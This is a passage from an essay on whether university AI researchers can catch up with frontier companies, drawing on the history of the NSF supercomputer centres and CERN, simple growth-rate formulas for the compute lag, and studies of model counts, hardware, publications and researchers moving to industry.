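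Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, wanted to simulate quasars and found the campus computers too small. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* reports that there were about a hundred suitable machines, but most belonged to companies or were busy with Defense Department work. He ended up using an American-made Cray-1 at a Max Planck institute in West Germany.

The Lax panel found that access depended on how a field paid for computing. Fusion and atmospheric research had national facilities that scientists elsewhere could use over a network. In fields where each researcher paid for computing from an individual grant, access was minimal, because the same grant also had to cover salaries. The panel also found that some supercomputers were underused while leading scientists were clamouring for time. Many of those scientists had no money to buy time and no fast network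 to use it over.

The NSF responded quickly, and in July 1984 it began buying time for researchers on existing machines, at first from Purdue University, the University of Minnesota and a subsidiary of Boeing. The following year it chose Princeton, Cornell, San Diego and Illinois as sites for new centres, with Smarr in charge at Illinois. Pittsburgh became the fifth after NASA donated a Cray. The Office of Technology Assessment put the federal cost of the five centres at about $200 million over five years, or roughly $600 million in today's money. New Jersey, private companies and the member universities also pledged $39.3 million to the Princeton centre, and IBM gave Cornell equipment and staff.

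Demand was slow to appear. In the 1985 fiscal year the NSF allocated 22,000 hours of supercomputer time, of which researchers used 5,000. At the start of the next fiscal year they were using more than 1,000 hours a month, over twice the previous average. The likeliest explanation is that the shortage was real and that fourteen years without machines had also left universities short of people who could use them. Supercomputers need specially written programs, and few academics had had the chance to learn how to write them. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a shortage of staff for the centres themselves. It is less likely that the scientists had exaggerated the shortage, though some of them had an interest in doing so. Smarr had written a paper for the Lax panel called "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities" before he got a centre to run. Kenneth Wilson, a Nobel laureate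 in physics who sat on the panel, led the lobbying, and his university, Cornell, got another centre.

Public money therefore closed this gap within about four years of the panel's report. Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues (2025) reviewed the panel's recommendations forty years later and found that access had broadened. They were less satisfied with the supply of trained people and scientific software, and with hardware, which companies increasingly design for markets other than science.

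The NSF had two advantages that a funder of AI research lacks today. The gap it faced came from neglect rather than a spending race among companies, and $200 million bought machines that were among the fastest in the world. San Diego's Cray X-MP/48 was as good as anything most companies had. Dongarra and colleagues write that today's "AI factories" dwarf even the fastest of the publicly ranked supercomputers, and that the gap widens every year. A government could still buy enough compute for most academic projects, but to keep up with the leading companies it would have to increase its spending as fast as they do.

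Machine learning researchers do have one advantage over other scientists, because chip designers now favour neural networks. Simulations in physics and engineering usually need 64-bit numbers, while neural networks can use 16 bits or fewer. According to figures in Dongarra and colleagues' paper, Nvidia's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic fell from 67 trillion operations per second on its H200 chip to 33 trillion on its 2026 Vera Rubin system, while its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 989 trillion to 4,000 trillion. A public machine built from commercial chips therefore suits an AI laboratory better than it suits the physicists who argued for the first centres.

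Particle physicists solved a similar problem by sharing equipment instead of expecting each university to have its own. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them wanted to pay for a large accelerator alone. Astronomers share large telescopes and compete for observing time. No company has bigger machines in these fields, so a shared one can be the most powerful available. Sharing can also lead to papers with thousands of authors. In 2015 two teams at CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors, and a paper like that would not help a doctoral student in machine learning who needs to be first author. Governments can also cancel shared projects. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it.

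### Gaps that stayed open

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries online for researchers. The queries came from about 650,000 customers over three months, and AOL had replaced each customer's name with a number. Academics who studied search engines badly wanted such data, because real users' queries and clicks show what people are looking for and whether they find it. But people search for their own names, towns and illnesses, and within days New York Times reporters had identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her queries. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, and its chief technology officer resigned.

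Since then, search companies have shared very little data of this kind. In 2020 Microsoft published 18 million pairs, each consisting of a query and a page that people clicked on, but nothing that links one person's queries. Researchers can use the pairs to study which page suits a query, but not how someone rephrases a question after a disappointing answer. That requires the person's sequence of queries, which also makes them identifiable.

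Query logs fit easily on an ordinary disk, so twenty years of cheaper computers have not helped. Only a company with millions of users can collect them, and after AOL's experience it has good reasons not to share them. A public search engine could in principle collect its own, but it would first have to attract the users, and it would face the same privacy objection. Chatbot companies' conversation records are an obvious parallel.

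The gap in chip manufacturing is one of money and expertise. A factory for the newest generation of chips costs about $20 billion, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at that level, down from more than twenty companies around 2001. According to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Older generations of chips become cheap to make, so a university can eventually get almost any kind of chip, but it still falls further behind the newest generation.

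Academics nevertheless remained important in semiconductors. Since 1981 an American service called MOSIS, set up with defence research money, has put designs from many universities on the same silicon wafer. Each group pays for only a small part of the wafer and can design and test chips without owning a factory. In the late 1990s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the FinFET, a transistor whose raised fin reduces current leakage. Intel brought a version of it to market in 2012, and the rest of the industry followed. To show that the idea worked, the group needed only equipment that could make a few experimental transistors, not a leading factory.

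This is encouraging for academics who want to invent methods and discouraging for those who want to build frontier systems. It also suggests asking whether, in AI, an experiment on a small model can convince the people who train large ones. With the FinFET, engineers understood from the physics why a fin would control the current better. Machine learning has much less theory of this kind, and a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one for reasons nobody foresaw.

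### The problem with choosing precedents

Those who tell students not to despair tend to cite translation and BERT, while those who want public computing tend to cite telescopes and CERN. Pessimists could cite chip factories and query logs. The table includes all of these, but it isn't a random sample, so the share of its rows in which the gap closed can't be used to estimate the odds for AI. That would require a list of all comparable gaps, compiled without regard to how they ended. No such list exists, and it would be hard to agree on what belongs in it.

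People probably remember the gaps that closed better than the ones that didn't. When academics catch up, somebody publishes the result and others retell it. When they don't, the researchers who minded most take jobs in industry, and the next generation chooses questions it can study with the equipment it has. After a while nobody regards the missing equipment as a gap. Electrical engineering departments, for example, don't treat their lack of a $20 billion chip factory as a crisis. If universities stop training large models for good, the complaints may well die down in the same way, and people could easily assume the problem had been solved.

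When a gap counts as closed also depends on the goal. Stanford's three GPU machines matched Google's network after the competition had moved to another kind of network. Academics won at n-gram translation three years before Google abandoned the method, and BERT reached laptops in the GPT-3 era. Each can count as a success if the goal was access to a particular system, but most were failures if the goal was to influence the field while that system was at the frontier. AlexNet is the clearest exception, and it didn't depend on Google's method getting cheaper.

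AI researchers have long tended to reason from their field's history. In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Sam Work (2016) interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in universities and companies and found that they constantly had the field's past cycles of hope and disappointment in mind. A sample this small, recruited through participants' recommendations, can't represent the whole field, but the habit also appears in print. Work mentions a 2008 editorial in the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that warned of another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, in the 2010s. Such winters had happened before, so the precedent was at least as good as the one from machine translation, but the 2010s instead brought AlexNet and the field's largest boom yet.

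## What growth rates imply about catching up

History can't give the odds that today's gap will close, but we can calculate what happens to it if present trends continue. The calculation needs three numbers:

- R is today's spending ratio between a frontier developer and an academic group.
- g is the factor by which frontier spending grows each year.
- d is the factor by which a fixed capability gets cheaper each year.

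Assume that the academic budget stays flat. Today's frontier model costs R times that budget. A year from now it will cost R/d times the budget, and after w years R/dʷ times. The group can afford it when this figure reaches 1, so dʷ = R, and

- affordability wait = ln R / ln d

where ln is the natural logarithm. The spending ratio is simpler:

- spending ratio after t years = R × gᵗ

Falling prices don't appear in it because both sides benefit from them equally.

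The lag takes one more step. Call the academic budget one unit. After t years it buys what dᵗ units buy today. The frontier developer's purchases grow by a factor of g × d a year, since it spends more and each dollar also goes further, so in year s it buys what R × (gd)ˢ units buy today. (For past years, s is negative.) The frontier stood where the group stands in year t when R × (gd)ˢ = dᵗ. Solving for s and subtracting it from t gives

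- lag after t years = (ln R + t × ln g) / ln(g × d)

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and a university group can spend $1 million, so R is 1,000. Let g be 2.5 and d be 4. The group must wait ln 1,000 / ln 4, or about five years, before it can train a model as good as the best one at the start. By then the company spends $98 billion on a run and the ratio is about 98,000. The lag is three years at the start, because the frontier advances tenfold a year (2.5 × 4) and a factor of 1,000 is three tenfold steps. By the end of the wait, the lag has grown to five years.

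If the company froze its spending today, both sides would improve fourfold a year and stay a factor of 1,000 apart. Covering that factor takes five years at that rate, so the lag would still rise to five years and then stay there.

The gap would close only if academic budgets grew faster than frontier spending or extra scale stopped improving results. If frontier spending grows by a factor of g each year and the academic budget by a factor of a, the ratio between them after t years is R × (g/a)ᵗ, where R is the starting ratio. To hold the ratio at 1,000, the group's $1 million budget would have to grow to $98 million in five years.

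### The newest figures

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Earlier estimates were lower. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year for the largest models, and Epoch AI estimated 2.4 times a year for a sample of 45 frontier models. Training compute has grown faster than cost, at about 5 times a year since 2020, because chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

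That improvement in chips is one part of d. The other is algorithmic efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Estimates of this fall vary widely.

The lowest estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, a factor of about 3, comes from prediction error on text. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a value of 2.8 from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who found that better algorithms doubled the effective value of a given amount of compute about every eight months. Higher estimates are based on benchmark scores. One, about 6, is for the compute needed to reach a given level of general benchmark performance. Another, 16 to 60, is for catching up, measured from when a model first reaches a score to when one that uses less compute matches it.

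Pairs of models in a table published by Epoch AI show how the very high figures arise. The table gives estimated training compute and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0 and took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an update of its R1 model that scores 142.2 and took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 4,000, which is implausible. A pair released further apart gives a much lower rate. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 beat its score 21 months later with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or somewhat more, since DeepSeek-V3 scores seven points higher.

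A short interval and an inefficient first model can therefore produce almost any catch-up rate. Followers can also train on text generated by the leading models, an advantage that has little to do with better algorithms. Academic groups are followers too, so the catch-up rate is in principle the right one for estimating how long they will wait, but I would not plan a laboratory's budget around a rate of 60.

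The price of reaching a fixed result provides a check on the whole of d, including the contribution from chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. Both rates are close to 1.49 × 2.8 = 4.2, but both are several years old.

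The table keeps R at 1,000, sets g to 3.5 and multiplies each estimate of algorithmic efficiency by 1.49 for better chips.

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Affordability wait | Lag now | Lag in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 4.8 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 6 times | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

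The wait ranges from a year and a half to nearly five years, depending on which side of the dispute over algorithms is right. In every row, the spending ratio reaches 525,000 after five years, and the lag grows because frontier spending grows.

A starting ratio of 1,000 is too low for many groups. The eight-GPU server from the Swahili project would deliver about 10²³ FLOP in a year of uninterrupted work. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. With that ratio and the lowest efficiency estimate, the wait is 6.0 years and the lag is 3.2 years. The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so a tenfold error in R changes it by only 1.6 years.

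All this assumes that academics benefit from the same falling prices as companies, but those who rented GPUs in 2026 did not. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 per cent that year, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic caused the rise by buying so much compute. Companies also keep some of their algorithms secret, and some improvements may work only in large models, either of which would lengthen the wait.

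### Cheaper compute helps the rich as well

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance each year.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with some new capability. As training costs fall, the large company gets the capability first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others has. It keeps its lead even though all three budgets stay constant. When they let its budget grow, as real companies' budgets do, the lead widens.

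For safety research, who gets a capability first matters more than how widely it eventually spreads. If a dangerous capability needs a very large model, the company that trains the model will encounter it first, and academics will be able to reproduce it only when many other people can too. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers to test their models and share their findings before then.

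Their argument has an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and spending a billion dollars would barely improve that. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, cheaper compute helps only the followers. The exception doesn't cover direct competition, as in financial trading, where a tiny advantage can capture all the profit.

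### When extra scale stops paying

Gundlach and colleagues turn this exception into a general prediction that small budgets will catch up. They use a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs, which relates a model's loss L to its training compute C:

- L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. More compute lowers it towards 1.7 but never below, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

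In the model, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. Better chips and algorithms multiply each developer's effective compute by 3.9 a year, and one developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold every year. The difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. At the peak, the richer developer's model gives the correct next token about 22 per cent more probability on average than the other developer's model does. After twenty years, it gives about 1 per cent more.

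The result follows from the equation, but by the twentieth year the richer developer would be spending $113 trillion on a training run, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. Spending would have to slow before most of the convergence happened, so the model is more believable as an account of diminishing returns than as a forecast.

It also matters whether loss measures what people want from a model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

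The gap between an academic model and a frontier model can shrink by one measure while growing by another. If a task has many steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets a fraction ε of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. If the academic model gets 1 step in 100 wrong and the frontier model 1 in 1,000, they can manage tasks of about 69 and 693 steps. If some years later both make a tenth as many errors, the difference in accuracy per step will have shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, while the frontier model's lead in task length will have grown from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

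Convergence will help academics who study bounded problems, such as whether a model can translate a sentence acceptably, but not those who study how far an AI system can get on its own in a month-long project. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even on bounded measures, the gap usually widens before it narrows.

### Four months behind, with someone else's model

Academics who download open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than those who train their own. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to 2025.

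To get this figure, the researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because when scores are uncertain, one model can be better than another without the difference being significant. When the researchers required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

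Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Even so, a lag of half a year is far shorter than the roughly three years for a group that has to train its own model.

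With an open-weight model, a company has already paid for the training. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take the group with eight GPUs about 42 years. But as in the Swahili project, researchers can't use a downloaded model to find out what different training data would have done. Nor do any of the formulas predict how long companies will keep releasing such models.

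Gundlach and colleagues found a hint of the same split. Among models that cost users about the same to run, the best were catching up with the overall frontier. But when they compared models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or widening.

### Whether frontier spending must slow

Growth of 3.5 times a year can't last indefinitely, and there are specific reasons to think it will end within several years.

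The leading companies have been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. To sustain fourfold growth, that investment would have to more than double every year from its 2026 level.

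Larger computing projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs within days, but a large data centre takes one to three years, a big power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so longer projects mean slower growth. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

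Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI reports that they have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that a developer facing a run of more than about nine months does better to wait for newer chips and methods. Runs should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, costs would then grow by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3.5. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once.

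The last reason is diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026) summarises her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

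These examples show that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality, but a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Better small models also don't give companies a reason to stop building large ones. If a new method makes a model with 8 billion parameters as good as one with 180 billion used to be, a company can apply the same method to a model with 180 billion. Hooker's case would be stronger if large models had stopped improving, but according to Epoch AI's index, they had not by late 2026.

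Spending had not slowed by then either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, and that total spending kept rising even as computation got cheaper, because people used so much more of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that this investment had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI had based its 2025 forecast of a slowdown on growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, so the slowdown had not begun when forecast.

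AI companies can still borrow to pay for compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. Google and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Anthropic announced the building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and by May 2026 its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Google stopped scaling its translation models when better ones no longer earned it anything, but Anthropic had not reached that point.

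However, these sums cover running models for customers as well as training them. Epoch AI has little data on closed models' training runs after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that spending on single runs, which g measures, has kept pace. Growth in the supply of chips has slowed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

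The later the slowdown comes, the further behind it leaves academics. Assuming the lowest efficiency estimate and a ratio of 1,000, a freeze in frontier spending today would leave the lag at 4.8 years. If the freeze came three years from now, the ratio would have reached about 43,000, and the lag would settle at 7.5 years.

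## Counts of models, papers, hardware and people

Universities have mostly stopped training large models, as we would expect if frontier spending has outgrown academic budgets in the way these growth rates imply. Besiroglu and colleagues took 650 notable machine learning models and selected the quarter that had used the most compute for their time. University teams built about 65 per cent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers built around 81 per cent in 2022.

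The sample is only about 160 models, a quarter of the 650, spread over several decades, so a few models more or less can shift the figure for a single year. But a fall from 65 per cent to 10 is too large for chance to explain, and other counts agree with it. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model that a university-led team had trained on unlabelled data by then was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences. Even with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the team used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the largest company model. Many of the other large models from outside industry were Chinese, because China's government pays for big training runs at laboratories such as BAAI in Beijing.

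The newest count is more lopsided. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies built 87, companies and universities together built five, and a university on its own built one. The count covers models of every size, so academics are now rare even outside the compute-heavy quarter.

Both counts depend on how "notable" is defined. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand and includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or collected many citations. Wide use can also qualify a model, but Besiroglu and colleagues excluded models that qualified only on that basis, since companies have customers and universities mostly don't. The other criteria still favour whoever has more compute, because training a larger model is often the easiest way to break a record. Citations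 favour companies too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Some of this advantage comes from within industry, because industry-funded papers mostly cite one another.

The count for 2025 may also be incomplete, because Stanford HAI used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, when models from late 2025 had had almost no time to collect citations. New models therefore qualify mainly on their test scores, and Epoch AI may later add university models from 2025 that turn out to be influential. It would have to add about ten such models to bring the academic share back to even 10 per cent.

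### Hardware, topics and code

Company researchers also report better hardware. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, teams with a company author used hardware that was on average about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 519 papers at random and could work out the training compute for only 109 of the models in them. Nobody knows whether the teams that left out hardware details had better or worse machines. The comparison also uses the chips' peak speed and ignores how long each team ran them, although one GPU can do as much calculation in eight weeks as eight GPUs do in one.

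About 30 per cent of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. The rest had hardware no better than that team's, and a well-equipped minority probably raised the companies' average.

Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning for words that suggest heavy computing. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in the use of such words was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 per cent.

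Besiroglu and colleagues took the words from abstracts that described large models. Company researchers wrote many of those abstracts, so the list may partly reflect how people in companies write. It also includes "deeper", "days" and "memory", and "memory" is part of the name of a common type of small network, long short-term memory. They say the result holds under reasonable changes to the list. But it doesn't show whether academics left these subfields or companies arrived, because the academic share also falls if companies double their output while academics write as many papers as before.

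Academics who can't train a large model can still study someone else's. Besiroglu and colleagues see a shift towards such work after Google released BERT in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. The shift is plausible, but the count includes papers by company researchers, and almost any model that becomes popular will have more papers about it after its first year. The count also probably understates how many people were studying BERT, because many language researchers publish at their own conferences instead of NeurIPS.

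Companies seem to share their code less often than academics do, though the evidence from NeurIPS is weak. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 565 papers for shared code, but only 94 presented a new model, and 69 of those came with code. Purely academic teams released their code 81 per cent of the time. The release rate fell as the share of company authors rose, and the estimates imply a rate of 49 per cent for teams with only company authors. With so few papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 19 to 80 per cent. The AI Index has firmer numbers for a different group, the 95 notable models of 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four.

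### Before and after 2012

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off after AlexNet's win in September 2012. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses this date to estimate how deep learning changed who publishes. It covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were on AI, and the other 47 were on subjects that deep learning had affected much less, such as algorithms and mobile computing.

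Company papers might have become more common at AI conferences anyway. To allow for this, Ahmed and Wahed used a technique called the generalised synthetic control method:

1. For each AI conference, a program takes the yearly number of company papers up to 2011 and finds the blend of trends from the 47 other conferences that best reproduces it.
2. It extends this blend to 2019, which gives a prediction of what would have happened without deep learning.
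3. It subtracts the prediction from the actual number.

If the prediction for 2016 is 50 company papers and the conference had 90, the estimated effect for that year is 40. Ahmed and Wahed averaged the effects over the ten conferences and the years 2012 to 2019. They did the same for universities, grouped by their place in the QS World University Rankings.

| Group | Effect, in papers per AI conference per year | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences |
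|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | 23 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (not significant) | 35 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 | 32 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | 22 |

The date seems to matter. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on company papers when they moved the turning point to 2009, or when they replaced the AI conferences with software engineering ones.

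The losses in the bottom two rows are relative to a prediction that accounts for each conference's growth. A university ranked 250th may well have published more AI papers in 2019 than in 2011, but fewer than predicted.

The top 50 universities gained almost as many papers as the companies did, partly because a joint paper counts once for each group. Papers that companies wrote with these universities rose by 26 per conference, about two-thirds of the universities' total gain. Papers that companies wrote with universities ranked 301 to 500 rose by only four. The size of the top 50's gain is uncertain, since it drops from 40 papers to 19 with the US News ranking, and to 18 if each author counts as a fraction of a paper. Universities ranked 201 to 300 show a loss in every version.

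Access to compute also varies among universities. A professor at a famous university may be able to use a company's compute through a co-author, while one at a lower-ranked university usually has no such partner. Notable models in the AI Index are similarly concentrated among top universities. Over the past decade, Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing each contributed to 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon to 25, compared with 191 for Google.

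Some of the inequality is older than deep learning. Microsoft published 3,302 papers at AI conferences between 2000 and 2019, more than all the historically black and Hispanic-serving institutions on Ahmed and Wahed's lists combined. The historically black institutions published so little before 2012 that deep learning made no measurable difference to them.

The comparison is good evidence that deep learning brought companies into AI research. It is weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because deep learning also made large datasets and trained specialists more valuable, and made AI profitable. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. The effect on company papers stayed small until 2014 and grew fastest after 2016, when much larger clusters were in use. This timing fits a compute explanation, but companies were also hiring quickly in those years. Brookings' *What should be done about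 the growing influence of industry* attributes the companies' lead to data, compute and people.

### Where the people went

Ahmed and Wahed returned to the subject with Neil Thompson in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), a policy article in *Science*. *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood's summary of the article for MIT, reports that industry now produces the year's largest model, measured by parameters, 96 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of people with a doctorate in AI take jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. The number of research faculty has stayed roughly flat since 2006, while hiring in industry has risen eightfold.

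*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on people. It matches published researchers to the US Census Bureau's employment records and follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

Their definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone who has published more papers in AI than in any other field, even if they have published only one. Industry is every employer except colleges, universities and a few kinds of training school. A programmer at a bank whose only paper was an AI paper written as a student counts as an AI researcher in industry, and so does a hospital scientist who has published mainly in AI.

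Industry's share of papers has changed much less, rising from 27 to 32 per cent over the same period. Most AI researchers in the United States now work outside universities, but universities still produce most of the papers. Academics published about 2.5 times as many papers per researcher as industry did at the start of the period, and about 4.5 times as many by the end.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had joined industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtaining 530 per cent more patents than would be expected from the second group. Patents were rare to begin with, so this increase raised the share of leavers who obtained any patent in a given year by only 6 percentage points. The two groups' output had followed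 similar trends before they moved, so the leavers had probably not already lost interest in publishing.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, get a similar result from different data. They traced the careers of about 150,000 people by linking computer science papers to online professional profiles. Five years after the move, those who had joined one of six big technology companies were publishing 57 per cent less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. The drop was 46 per cent for AI papers and 65 per cent for other computer science papers. They estimate the loss at about 1,050 AI papers a year. They warn that this is too high if people write more papers than usual just before a company hires them, and too low if their output would otherwise have kept rising. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

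One leading AI conference publishes referees' scores for every paper, including rejected ones. Miserocchi and colleagues also used these scores to compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had been rated similarly, looking at people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Companies can therefore use publications to pick out people whose training universities paid for.

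The best-known departures are those of professors. Segye Ilbo's *Beyond the Salary Gap to GPUs and Data* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article, reports that bids for the AlexNet team's company reached $44 million, although it had three people and no product. In 2014 Google's DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford spin-offs, and in 2016 Apple put a University of Washington professor in charge of machine learning after buying his start-up. Akcigit and colleagues describe a former student of one of them who recently gave up a tenured post in Pittsburgh to found an AI company.

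Researchers who move to industry often keep a university post. Three of the Oxford founders were professors who kept theirs, and DeepMind gave the university research funding. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5 per cent of AI researchers whose main job was at a university had a second job, up from 9.9 per cent before. The census records leave out most consulting, so the true figure is higher.

Professors are also a small part of the movement from universities to industry. Large companies hired 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or 12 a year, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. Most researchers who leave are younger. In 2021, about 6.6 per cent of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 3.4 per cent across all ages.

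Money may explain many of these moves. In 2021 the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.94 million a year and the top 1 per cent in universities at least $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. Moving to industry raised an AI researcher's pay by 63 per cent more than moving to another university did. For scientists in general the figure was 23 per cent. A researcher who joins Google gets both a higher salary and more compute, and employment records don't show which of them motivated the move. The census data end a year before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the crisis of 2023 sent more people to industry.

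### Queues inside Google

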